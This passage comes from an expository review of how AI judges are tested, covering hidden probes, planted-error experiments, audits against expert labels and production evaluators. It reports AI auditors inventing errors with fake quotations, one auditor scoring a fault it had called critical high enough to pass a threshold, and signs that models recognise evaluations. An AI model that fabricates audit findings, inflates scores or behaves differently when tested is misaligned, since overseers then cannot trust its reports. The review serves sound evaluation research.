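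Crowdsourcing platforms hide test questions among real ones because workers may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Probes should also be hidden among real items, because a judge's verdict can depend on anything in its input. If a probe is shorter than the real items, or lacks the customer's order history, the judge may give it a different verdict than it would give the same error in real work. Sending probes through the same system as real answers, in the same format, avoids this.

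The balance of answers among the probes matters for measuring both error rates, and balance can also affect a judge's behaviour. A judge that sees one item at a time cannot learn the probes' mix of answers the way Le's workers did. But if its instructions contain examples, the mix of answers in those examples can influence it, as in the earlier experiment with mostly "yes" examples. A judge that grades many items in a single prompt might be influenced in a similar way.

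Pay has no such role for an automated judge. The slow improvement that Liu, Cai and colleagues found comes from annotators who save effort. A judge does not work less carefully because the pass mark is easy to reach, so the ordinary binomial calculations apply. A judge also does not get tired, so testers can schedule repeat tests around changes to the model, the instructions or the material, instead of after every few items. However, if a judge grades a long series in one conversation, the earlier items may affect its later verdicts. A tester can check this by placing the same probes near the beginning of some conversations and near the end of others.

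Requesters also guard against wrong answers by asking several workers the same question. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Five copies of the same AI judge tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority may be hardly more accurate than one copy. Before relying on a majority vote, a developer can run all the judges on the same probes and count how often most of them are wrong on the same probe.

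## Experiments that plant errors for AI judges to find

Researchers test AI judges much as requesters test crowd workers with altered records. They take a good answer, make one damaging edit and check whether the judge's verdict changes. The judge grades both versions, so a judge that rejects every answer doesn't pass the test by rejecting the edited one.

The design comes from mutation testing in software engineering. A programmer makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and reruns its tests. If every test still passes, the tests cannot detect that bug. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applies the idea to AI judges of class diagrams, which show the kinds of object a program handles and how they are related. The tester deletes a class from a sound diagram, or alters one of its details, and checks whether the judge penalizes the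 defect.

### An early test with 2,400 altered answers

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 questions and then plant errors in its answers. Students who knew the typical mistakes of language models compared every altered answer with the original and decided whether it deserved a lower score. The final set had 1,884 answers with damaging edits of 22 kinds, from misspellings to wrong formulas, and 516 with neutral edits.

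On average, the five judges missed more than half of the damaging edits. GPT-4 Turbo was the best judge when it had no correct answer to compare with. The table shows how often it gave the edited answer the same score as the original, except in the last row, which shows how often it gave the edited answer full marks.

| What the judge received | Writing errors | Factual errors | Ignored instructions | Reasoning errors | Neutral edits |
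|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Question, answer and scoring rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Question, answer and a correct answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

The neutral edits suggest that the simpler instructions did not work better, although Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that they did. Without a rubric, the judge changed its score after 52% of all damaging edits, but also after 29% of neutral ones. With the rubric, the figures were 33% and 4%, so the gap grew from 23 to 29 points. Some of the simpler judge's apparent catches were probably random score changes. The rubric also used a scale from 1 to 3, which left little room for small deductions, and extending it to 5 helped slightly.

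Another judge, Llama 3 70B, gave full marks to at most 5% of the damaged answers in each category when it had a correct answer to compare with. But it also gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with neutral edits, so its low miss rate came mostly from harsh grading. These models are now long out of date, and their miss rates are a poor guide to current judges.

### Judges that hold steady and miss damage

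In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues measure both reactions for a single criterion, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They say that no earlier work had measured how judges react to damaging edits, although Doddapaneni and colleagues had done so two years before. Their two figures are

S = the share of neutral edits after which the verdict stays the same

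R = the share of damaging edits after which the verdict changes

One family of language models wrote the edits, a second checked that each edit changed only what it should, and the judges came from other families. Three human annotators decided which edits were damaging. They saw the original and edited versions in random order, with the evidence, and did not know which was which. Each pair of annotators agreed about 85% of the time. If a language model had made these decisions and mistaken a damaging edit for a harmless one, a judge that made the same mistake would have been scored as correct.

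A judge can raise R just by changing its verdict more often, so Chen and colleagues asked the judges for numerical grades and set each judge's cutoff between verdicts so that S was at least 90%. Across seven judges and four domains, S averaged 94.5% and R averaged 31.9%.

The damaging edits were of two kinds. Some made a claim too broad, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others kept the scope the same but made the claim too strong, by changing "may improve" to "improves" or adding "substantially".

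| Judge | S | R | R, claim covers too much | R, claim is too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 56% | 63% | 50% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 91% | 45% | 47% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 41% | 47% | 35% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91% | 25% | 36% | 14% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 98% | 17% | 24% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98% | 9% | 10% | 9% |

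Most of these are small, cheap models, so the results don't show how the strongest models would do. Claude Haiku had the best score, 56%, but when it graded the same sentence again, it repeated its grade only 41% of the time. These fluctuations explain little of its score, because they would also change its verdicts on neutral edits, and it changed only 8% of those. GLM's grades clustered on so few values that only two cutoffs were usable, and it may have detected some changes that its grades were too coarse to show.

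All seven judges reacted more often to claims that covered too much than to claims that were too strong, by 12 percentage points on average (95% interval 5 to 19). The size of the edits does not explain the difference, since both kinds typically changed the length of a sentence by about 5%. But the rates for individual edit types overlap. The judges reacted to 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", and to 21% of those that deleted a hedge such as "may". Yet they reacted to 38% of the edits that deleted the conditions of a finding, which count as making a claim too strong, and to only 30% of those that widened the population. Chen and colleagues later tried a different grouping of the seven edit types that fitted the results slightly better. A tester should therefore report each type separately. Chen and colleagues also claim in the abstract that instructions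 to be accurate push the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite directions, but they had not run that experiment.

They also suggest that earlier tests did not reveal the weakness because surface features such as length predict many of the labels in public test sets.

### Why S and R need separate pass marks

Chen and colleagues prove that neither S nor R limits the other. For any probabilities s and r, a judge could keep its verdict with probability s after a neutral edit and change it with probability r after a damaging one. No edit is both neutral and damaging, so s and r can be chosen independently, and the judge has S = s and R = r. For example, a judge that always answers "pass" has an S of 100% and an R of zero, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of zero and an R of 100%.

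The proof shows that a tester cannot infer R from S, even when S is perfect. It doesn't show whether S and R tend to be correlated in practice, because its imaginary judge, unlike any real one, knows which edits are damaging.

Combining the two into one score can hide the difference. If the score is

w × S + (1 − w) × R

a judge that always answers "pass" scores w, so it meets any pass mark of w or below. With equal weights it scores 50%, and a pass mark of 60% would keep it out. The danger is greater when a test contains many more neutral edits than damaging ones. Suppose there are 80 neutral edits and 20 damaging ones, and the pass mark is 80 correct reactions. The judge that never reads its input gets all 80 neutral edits right and passes. A judge that holds steady on 90% of the neutral edits and notices 35% of the damage gets 72 + 7, or 79, and fails.

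Chen and colleagues avoid this by interpreting a judge's R only if its S meets a minimum fixed in advance.

### Generating the tests automatically

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the research organization RAND that builds such tests for any AI judge. The tool starts from a benchmark whose answers have known labels. A language model writes versions of each answer that should reverse the verdict, and versions with a different layout, wording or length that should not change it. A second model checks that each version has the intended effect, and a person can then accept, edit or reject it.

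The tool can also alter the records of AI agents working on long tasks. One model plans the changes, and another edits the messages one by one, taking the earlier changes into account. Reviewers accepted all the altered short texts and essays as written, but they had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records that the tool had altered to break the grading rules. The main reason was that safety training restricted what the editing model would write.

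Dev and colleagues tested four judges on three sets of texts, mostly with about ten items per test. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on the first two sets and graded the essays in the third from 1 to 6. The table shows the judges' average agreement with the expected score.

| Version | National-security misuse | Harmful content | Student essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 83% | 68% | 38% |
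| Changed layout (three tests) | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Verdict should reverse | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally disturb judges more than wording changes do. The essay results do not support this, because the judges did no better on exact copies than on reformatted ones. Their low scores on the essays are probably because it is hard to give the expected grade out of six.

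The judges also missed half of the reversals in the first set, with individual judges catching between 3 and 7 out of 10. Some of these misses may be due to flaws in the rewrites. Reviewers found nothing to correct in the rewrites, whereas the annotators in Chen and colleagues' study rejected 15% of the damaging edits that had passed an automatic check. Dev and colleagues name Llama 4 Maverick the most reliable judge overall, based on averages across all the tests. But seven of the eight tests in the first set expect an unchanged verdict, so such an average is a poor measure of whether a judge notices damage.

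On the agent records, three judges each caught 14 of the 16 planted violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. The exact 95% intervals for these detection rates are 62% to 98% and 41% to 89%, so the test is too small to rank the judges. It does show that they made different kinds of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed 4 of the 16 records that the tool had altered to satisfy the rules, while the others each wrongly failed one.

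The RAND tool applies the same general kinds of edit whatever the judge is looking for. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) instead generates ideas for edits from the judge's criterion. Across five domains, it produced 3.7 times as many valid groups of tests as the RAND tool, and its scores ranked faithfulness judges in much the same order as human labels did. It found weaknesses in every domain, including professionalism and toxicity, where the RAND tool had found none. A judge that passes a set of general edits may therefore still fail on edits designed for its task.

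### Errors that a judge reports but does not penalize

An AI judge often writes an explanation before giving a score, and the two can disagree. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested an AI auditor of research packages, which store a study's claims, experiments, code and failed attempts in linked files. They planted five faults in each of 23 packages. One was a claim in favour of an approach that the package's own records listed as a failure.

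The auditor reported this fault in all 23 packages and called it critical in 22. Its rubric required a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 in such cases, but the auditor gave 3 or 4. In 17 packages it also rounded the average score up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. A program that read only the score would therefore have missed the fault, even though the report described it.

Two other experiments had the same problem. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that some explanations mentioned the planted error even though the score had not changed. Dev and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their tests on agent records because its reasoning often didn't match its score. A tester should therefore count a planted error as caught only if it changes the output that will be used, whether that is a score, a verdict or a written report.

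The auditor found 95 of the 115 planted faults, but Liu and colleagues scored it generously, counting a fault as found if the auditor reported any problem with the right claim or experiment, even a different problem. They also ran the test only on altered packages, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. The auditor found all 23 claims that had been made too broad, a much better result than that of the judges in Chen and colleagues' study. But these claims came from a template that gave a narrow result universal scope, which is easier to notice than one changed word.

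The auditor did worst on experiments labeled as testing a claim that didn't exist, finding 5 of 23. It worked through the package claim by claim and never listed the experiments, so it was unlikely to notice one that no claim mentioned. An ordinary script could find all of these broken links.

### Errors that a judge invents

A judge asked to list errors can report ones that don't exist. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

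| Papers in each request | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 144 | 4 (3%) |

In the largest batches, the model returned complete tables with page numbers and supposed quotations, but it had invented nearly all the errors it listed. These included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which appeared in none of the papers. In a paper that contained the phrase "volcano dance", the model reported "disco dance".

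Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse under a larger workload, but the largest batches had only one more paper than the batch of seven, in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address. It may have failed to open the papers in the larger batches and made up results instead, and the experiment cannot separate this from overload. It covered only one model, with one run per batch. It does show that an audit can be almost entirely invented and still look real. A program can expose such invention by searching the paper for each phrase the audit quotes.

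Some of the unplanted errors that models report are real. In one of the single-paper tests, the model listed six errors, none of them planted, and nobody checked whether the original paper contained them. Parekh and colleagues cite another experiment in which most of the unplanted errors that models reported were real mistakes in the original documents. Published papers are therefore unsafe as known-good probes until somebody has checked them for errors.

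### Checking the planted errors

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, describe in unusual detail how planted errors can go wrong. They trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated risk for a group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as age 69. GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models by asking them for predictions, without knowing which were flawed.

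A program chose the flaws at random. One flaw reversed a risk factor that turned out to have almost no effect in that model, so an auditor that missed it would have been marked wrong even though there was hardly anything to find. Liu and Yang redrew that flaw before the audits began and added a rule that the program could reverse only factors that changed the predicted odds by at least about 28%. GPT-6 Astra later missed only the smallest reversal, of a factor that changed the odds by about a third. The other reversed factors changed them by at least 55%.

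The review also found that when the auditor's code caused an error, the message revealed the layer of the program that added the flaw, so the auditor could have recognized an altered model without examining its predictions. Liu and Yang removed that information and made sure that flawed and clean models answered every request in the same form. They later read all the auditor's requests and found no attempt to look inside the models, which it was supposed to examine only through their predictions.

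Edited texts can also contain clues that they were edited. "Dolphin choir" accounted for 37 of the 60 absurd phrases in Parekh and colleagues' test, so a model that read several papers could learn to look for it. Chen and colleagues kept each edited sentence within 10% of its original length and rejected edits that changed its style.

Instructions alone do not ensure that a model writes the intended edits. Chen and colleagues told a model to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, but it kept adding phrases such as "in practice", which imply something about the evidence. Annotators judged that 67% of the edits in the first batch changed how much the sentence claimed. Revising the instructions three times did not solve the problem, but using a program to reject any edit that contained a listed phrase reduced the share to 11%.

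Much of the remaining disagreement came from one annotator, who usually thought that a clarifying phrase, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", made a claim stronger. The other two annotators almost never thought so.

A tester also needs to know that the errors can be found. Liu and Yang wrote an audit script that looked for the three kinds of flaw. In a trial run it found none of the planted patient groups, so they improved its search method. The final version found all 24 flaws, which confirmed that predictions alone were enough to find them.

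GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). On the clean models, which served as known-good probes, it still reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits, with an average of 17 problems per audit. Most of the reports that failed Liu and Yang's check described real but small features of the models, and 15% of all the reports they could check described something they could not find in the model. The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits, so a reader who started at the top would have found it quickly. On clean models, the first item passed the check in only 6 of the 24 audits.

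Comparing two versions of an answer also requires the judge to stay the same. Companies that resell access to many models may run the same model on different suppliers' computers, sometimes in a compressed form that behaves differently. Chen and colleagues therefore fixed the supplier as well as the model and repeated any request that went to another supplier. Mohammadi published all 2,000 of the judges' raw verdicts from the refund-desk experiment, along with a digital fingerprint of each judge's instructions, so others can tell whether the instructions have changed.

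### From planted errors to real work

A judge has a real weakness if it misses a planted error that has passed these checks. If it repeatedly overlooks deleted hedges, for example, nobody should rely on it to notice them, however well it agrees with people in general. A good result is harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra was told which three kinds of problem to report, so its 96% does not show how often it would find a kind of flaw that the instructions didn't mention.

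An average detection rate also depends on how many errors of each kind the tester planted. Suppose a judge reacts to 21% of deleted hedges and 45% of strengthened quantifiers, the average rates in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If 90 of 100 planted errors are deleted hedges and 10 are strengthened quantifiers, it reacts to about 23 of them. If the numbers are reversed, it reacts to about 43. A tester who knew how common each kind was in real work could adjust the average, but the real errors of each kind might still be easier or harder to detect than the planted ones. Checks on the planted errors also make them less typical, because they remove the doubtful cases that real work contains.

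Parekh and colleagues cite two earlier results that illustrate how detection rates for planted and real errors may differ. When experts inserted inconsistencies into long technical documents, the best model found 64% of them. In 83 published papers with errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, no model found more than 21% of the errors. The two tests used different documents and kinds of error, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from planting. To measure how often a judge misses real errors, a tester needs real items that experts have already graded.

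## Audits of AI judges against expert labels

An audit of an AI judge compares its verdicts with those of experts on items from real work. Audits are expensive, so developers want to know whether a judge that catches planted errors will also agree with the experts. A few studies have tested judges both ways.

### From planted errors to real ones

*Certifying the Judge* examines judges of theorems and specifications written in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It scores each judge on four properties that a program can test without human labels. The judge should lower its score when the tester plants a bug, lower it when the tester removes part of a specification, and keep it stable when the tester repeats or rewords the question. The fourth property, identity, presumably means that the judge should rate a specification as a perfect match for itself.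 The paper combines the results into a trust index and checks whether the index ranks eight judges in the same order as their agreement with human raters.

The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was 0.91 with one pass of human labels, 0.74 with another and 0.83 with their average. The reaction to removed specifications was the best single predictor, followed by the reaction to planted bugs. Identity and stability were weaker predictors, which is unsurprising because a judge that always gives the same score is perfectly stable.

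With only eight judges, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.83 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.97, and the one around 0.74 starts barely above zero. The choice of judges also made a high correlation easier to reach. Besides strong models, the eight included weaker baselines and controls, one of which scored at random while another only measured how far two texts differed. If there were four strong judges, two weak ones and two controls, an index that put these groups in the right order but ranked the judges within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.86. The four tests may therefore only separate working judges from useless ones, which is much easier than choosing between two good judges.

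A correct ranking would also leave the error rates unknown. *ProofPatch* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether Lean statements faithfully expressed the intended mathematics.

| Source of the statements | Flagged as unfaithful | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 29 | 29 (100%) |
| The benchmark ProofNetVerif | 799 | 723 (90%) |
| Graduate-level mathematics | 78 | 40 (51%) |

Flags are less often right when unfaithful statements are rarer, so a difference in base rates could explain part of the drop, but not all of it. The judge wrongly flagged 38 of 143 graduate-level statements. At least 40 of the 143 were unfaithful, so at most 103 were faithful, and the false-alarm rate was at least 37%. The overall totals imply a rate of at most 16% on the other statements. Testing the judge only on the synthetic statements would not have revealed the higher false-alarm rate on graduate-level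 ones.

Who wrote a probe can matter as much as how difficult it is. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that AI judges were more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people. All the judges underrated the correctness of the human-written code. If a developer tests a judge on human-written probes and then uses it to grade model-written code, its detection and false-alarm rates will probably both be lower than they were on the probes.

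Testers can sometimes audit a judge on naturally occurring errors without experts. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the language model gpt5.3-codex wrote formal specifications for programming problems and then judged them, while test cases supplied the answer key. The model caught 142 of the 191 bad specifications (74%) and wrongly rejected 26 of the 336 good ones (8%). This method works only where a program can check the answer, and a specification that passes every test case may still be wrong.

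### A pass mark that barely tested the judge

The 96% agreement that Naboulsi measured on 50 citations is for a two-stage pipeline. A program first looks up each citation in bibliographic databases. The AI judge, which can search the web, then examines only the citations that the program could not confirm. The program alone agreed with the hand-checked labels on 46% of the citations, so adding the judge raised agreement by 50 percentage points.

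The pipeline classified only four more citations correctly than a program that always answers "real". The reported significance test (p = 0.125) implies that the pipeline made no mistakes on citations the program got right, so it must have recognized four of the six fabrications in the sample. That result is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 22% to 96%, so the judge met its 90% pass mark even though its ability to catch fabrications was almost unknown.

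For the second check, Naboulsi drew 150 citations from four groups, oversampling fabrications. When the results were weighted by each group's size in the full data, the pipeline scored 72%, well above the 55% from always giving the same answer. The figures for three of the groups show where the errors were.

| Group | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| The judge overruled the program and said "real" | 43 of 45 (96%) |
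| The judge said "fabricated" | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| The program said "real" and the judge never looked | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Naboulsi had expected the program's "real" verdicts, which it gave to 8,860 of the 40,840 citations, to be reliable. An error rate of 40% would mean about 3,500 of those verdicts were wrong, though with only 20 labels the number could be from 1,900 to 5,400. The judge then re-examined 6,852 of these citations, and the corrections changed the study's main result. Among models trained to follow instructions, asking for citations increased the share of answers with fabrications by 39.5 percentage points, up from 25.5 before the corrections.

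An audit therefore needs labelled items from every route to a verdict, including routes that bypass the judge. In Texas, fixed rules scored some essays as zero, which left the same kind of gap.

Naboulsi supplied all the labels, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed with them. When the judge evaluated 500 citations again from exactly the same prompts, about one verdict in six changed.

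### High agreement and few errors found

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether language models can check the labels of BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made up of sentence pairs in which one sentence is labelled acceptable. About 20 people had already chosen the more natural sentence in each of 348 pairs. In 19 pairs, no more than half chose the sentence labelled acceptable, so a good checker should flag these pairs as doubtful. Tang and Qu compared the choices of models and people with the majority choice of the remaining raters.

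| Checker | Agreement with the majority | Doubtful pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Five people, by majority | 93% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 17% |

Accepting every label would give about 95% agreement with the majority, so the models' high agreement mostly reflects how rarely they questioned a label. When they rated each sentence separately instead of choosing between two, they found 38% to 52% of the doubtful pairs but also flagged more good ones. The difference between models and people may be smaller than the table suggests, because 19 pairs is a small sample. On a similar benchmark in Quebec French, the models found 38% to 46% of the 112 doubtful pairs by choosing between sentences, and one person found half.

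The Gemini checker's false alarms also tended to fall on pairs that other language models found hard. Tang and Qu gave both benchmarks to ten other language models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, these models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs the checker flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting everything it flagged raised their average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference. A developer who used this checker to clean the benchmark would make it easier for language models without noticing.

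Correlations can hide weaknesses, just as agreement rates can. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, three AI judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.92 overall. Among pairs of database entries that truly matched, the correlation was only 0.23 to 0.41 when the prompt revealed the entries' names. Correlations tend to be lower when most items deserve similar scores, but the overall figure would still mislead anyone using the judge to grade matches.

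### Labels that length and layout can predict

Chen and colleagues tested how well simple predictors could reproduce the labels in five public test sets using only surface features of the answers. When the predictors saw both answers in a pair, they reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, with the highest figure for MT-Bench, a set of human votes between chatbot answers. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower end of the range is not alarming. When the predictors saw the answers one at a time, the same sets looked sound, so the problem affects judges that compare answers more than judges that grade them singly.

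The cause, according to Chen and colleagues, is that a label often comes from how the item was produced. If a stronger model wrote all the preferred answers, for example, their length and formatting will reveal which ones they are. Controlling for one such feature can backfire. RewardBench required preferred answers to be no longer than rejected ones, so the shorter answer is the right choice in 59.7% of pairs.

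People may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information, so these figures do not prove that the labels are wrong. They do make a high agreement rate weaker evidence that a judge is good. Suppose a surface rule gives the right answer for 67% of pairs and a judge agrees with 80% of the labels. The judge could agree with the labels on every pair where the rule works and on only 39% of the pairs where it fails. A tester can check for this by separately reporting the judge's agreement on the pairs where the rule fails.

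### Choosing between research proposals

For some tasks, even experienced people struggle to produce a usable answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time. Afterwards, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five, where they estimated human agreement at 77%.

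The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the comparisons, with a margin of about 10 points either way. Part of that score may be luck, because Baig and colleagues tested several models, and the top score among ten models guessing independently would average about 58%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so strength on other tasks does not seem to carry over to this one.

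The human figure is uncertain too, because few researchers had scored the same proposals. Baig and colleagues estimated it by picking a random researcher from the opposite pair for each proposal, then checking which proposal got the higher score. Another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 of the 92 comparisons, and agreement on those was 83%. By either measure, people did considerably better than the best model.

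Accuracy also depended on the type of comparison. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 comparisons between proposals written for different research questions. If these were among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A developer could use this finding to revise the judge's instructions, but could not have identified that change from the overall accuracy of 60%.

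Agreement with experts is only a proxy for correctly predicting which research will succeed, so known outcomes make a better answer key when they are available.

### Items with more than one reasonable verdict

Guerdan and colleagues argue that many items have no single correct verdict, although audits against expert labels normally assume that every item has one and that enough experts will find it. Raters can reasonably differ about whether a comment is toxic or an answer helpful, and a single rater may find both verdicts acceptable. Making raters choose one verdict hides this. If 60 of 100 raters call a comment toxic, it may be that 60 think it clearly toxic and 40 think it clearly harmless, or that all 100 could accept either verdict and 60 happened to pick "toxic". Adding raters would measure the 60–40 split more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

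This can lead a developer to choose the worse judge. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear cases and the other 40 could reasonably go either way, but most people who have to choose call those 40 toxic.

| | Clear cases right | Verdict on the other 40 | Agreement with the majority label | Verdicts nobody could defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 of 60 | "not toxic" | 60% | 0 |
| Judge B | 45 of 60 | "toxic" | 85% | 15 |

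Ordinary validation selects judge B, although judge A never makes a clear mistake. Guerdan and colleagues show that forced choices reveal what raters consider reasonable only if the options cover every case, for instance by including "maybe" for comments that could go either way.

In one experiment, five commercial language models rated the toxicity of online comments, and the usual method of choosing a judge picked one that performed 34% worse. The experiment covers only one dataset, and the size of the loss depends on taking the raters' ambiguity into account. The loss is less of a concern for a developer who only wants to predict how most people would vote when forced to choose.

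Pooling several people's ratings also makes judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested AI judges on summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, and found that pooled labels often make the judges appear to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree. Part of the reason may be that the majority is a more accurate standard than another individual. If raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, two of them agree on 68% of pass/fail items, while a judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the majority of five raters on 77%. Scoring the judge and a held-out person against the same group of raters, as Tang and Qu did, removes this advantage.

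One reply to the objection is to test the judge only on clear cases. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, used an AI judge to classify the responses. Where two human annotators agreed, the judge matched them in 84% to 96% of cases on most questions. The exception was a question with four options about what happened to the chatbot's original claim, where agreement was only 45%. Reducing the options to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim raised agreement to 85%.

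The study suggests that the four-way distinction itself was hard, because the judge agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.52 and 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance). But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the judge did not do well even where both people gave the same answer, an error that the overall comparison had hidden.

A judge's results on clear cases don't show how it performs on the others. Guerdan and colleagues propose scoring judges against the spread of ratings instead. Raters mark every verdict they find reasonable, and the developer decides what share of raters must accept a verdict before it counts. Judge A would then get full marks in the example above. This method is more work for raters, and the developer has to justify the threshold. A threshold of 10% would make almost any verdict acceptable, while 90% might leave some comments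 with no acceptable verdict at all.

Clear cases seem better for planted probes, because the tester can discard any edit whose effect is disputable. An expert-labelled sample meant to represent real work should keep its unclear items and record the full range of ratings. Dropping the unclear items would make the sample easier, and the error rates measured on it would be misleading about how the judge performs on real work.

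### When few experts label the same items

Comparing an AI judge with people requires knowing how well people agree with each other, but most labelling projects give each item to only one or two people. If ten people label 100 items, with two people per item, each pair of people shares only about two items on average.

A team is more likely to make the wrong decision about a judge when too few items are labelled by both experts. Suppose the team accepts a judge if its measured agreement with the expert labels is at least as high as a second expert's. The judge's true agreement is 75% and the second expert's is 80%, so the team should reject the judge. If both experts label 100 items, the team would accept it about 20% of the time. If the second expert labels only 30 of the 100, that rises to about 28%.

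Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects in which different people label different items. It measures how well human annotators agree with each other, then how well a mixed panel of people and the model agrees. The model passes if the test shows that the mixed panel's agreement is lower than the humans' by no more than a set margin. Because passing requires this evidence, a small sample makes it harder to pass, whereas it made a lucky pass more likely under the team's rule above.

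About 100 annotated items are often enough for this test. Its outcome depended more on the dataset than on the model or prompt, so a developer who has validated a judge for one task still needs to validate it for the next. The test measures only agreement, so it cannot detect errors that the judge shares with people. If both overlook a deleted "may" in a scientific claim, they will agree perfectly. A planted probe can reveal the mistake because its answer key comes from the edit, so probes are worth using even when expert labels are available.

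### Items that look like tests

Probes would poorly predict how judges grade real work if judges graded more carefully whenever an item looked like a test. Language models sometimes reason about how somebody will grade or reward them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour. According to the card, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", partly because there are signs that the model can recognize evaluations.

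That evidence concerns models carrying out tasks, and it is an open question whether they also behave differently when they grade. A tester could check by planting the same error in two versions of an item, one that looks like ordinary work and one with obvious signs of a test, such as a made-up company name or a reference to a benchmark. If the judge catches the error more often in the second version, its results on obvious probes overstate how well it will do on real items.

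## Evaluators in use: what their planted cases caught and missed

Companies that run evaluators every day sometimes publish what went wrong with them. Their reports can show that a fault happens in practice, including one that no experiment was designed to find, but not how common it is, because companies choose what to publish. They also rarely show which repair helped, because a team with an urgent problem tends to change several things at once. MagicSchool's report has both limits, but it describes its planted cases in unusual detail.

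### MagicSchool's planted failures

MagicSchool has 21 evaluators for its school software, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, praising poor work or breaking off mid-sentence. The evaluators send flags to analysts, who decide whether the product needs a change, but do not block any responses. Over six months, they raised 140,000 flags in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second AI judge did not confirm 94% of those flags.

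To reduce the false alarms without losing real failures, Rohlfs and colleagues built two test sets. One contains 570 planted failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator, all meant to be severe and unmistakable. The other contains 2,482 difficult but realistic requests with ordinary responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team expected most of these responses to be acceptable but did not label them, so the second set measures how often an evaluator flags a response, not how often it is wrong.

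Four evaluators counted as critical: student safety, unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, discrimination and factual accuracy. A new version of any of these had to catch all of its planted failures. The other 17 had to catch a share that the team judged adequate. Among the versions that qualified, the team preferred the one that flagged the fewest benchmark responses, and then the cheapest. The team rejected one candidate for student safety because it missed a single planted failure, a response that answered a student's academic question but ignored the distress in the same message.

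The team changed the judge models, the instructions and the number of runs. The old instructions for detecting excessive praise, for example, failed any response with three or more phrases of praise close together, which wrongly flagged a lot of warm but useful feedback. Under the new ones, a response fails only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise is obvious on a first careful reading and crowds out the teaching. Some of the drop in flags therefore comes from a narrower definition of failure.

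### Panels that must be unanimous

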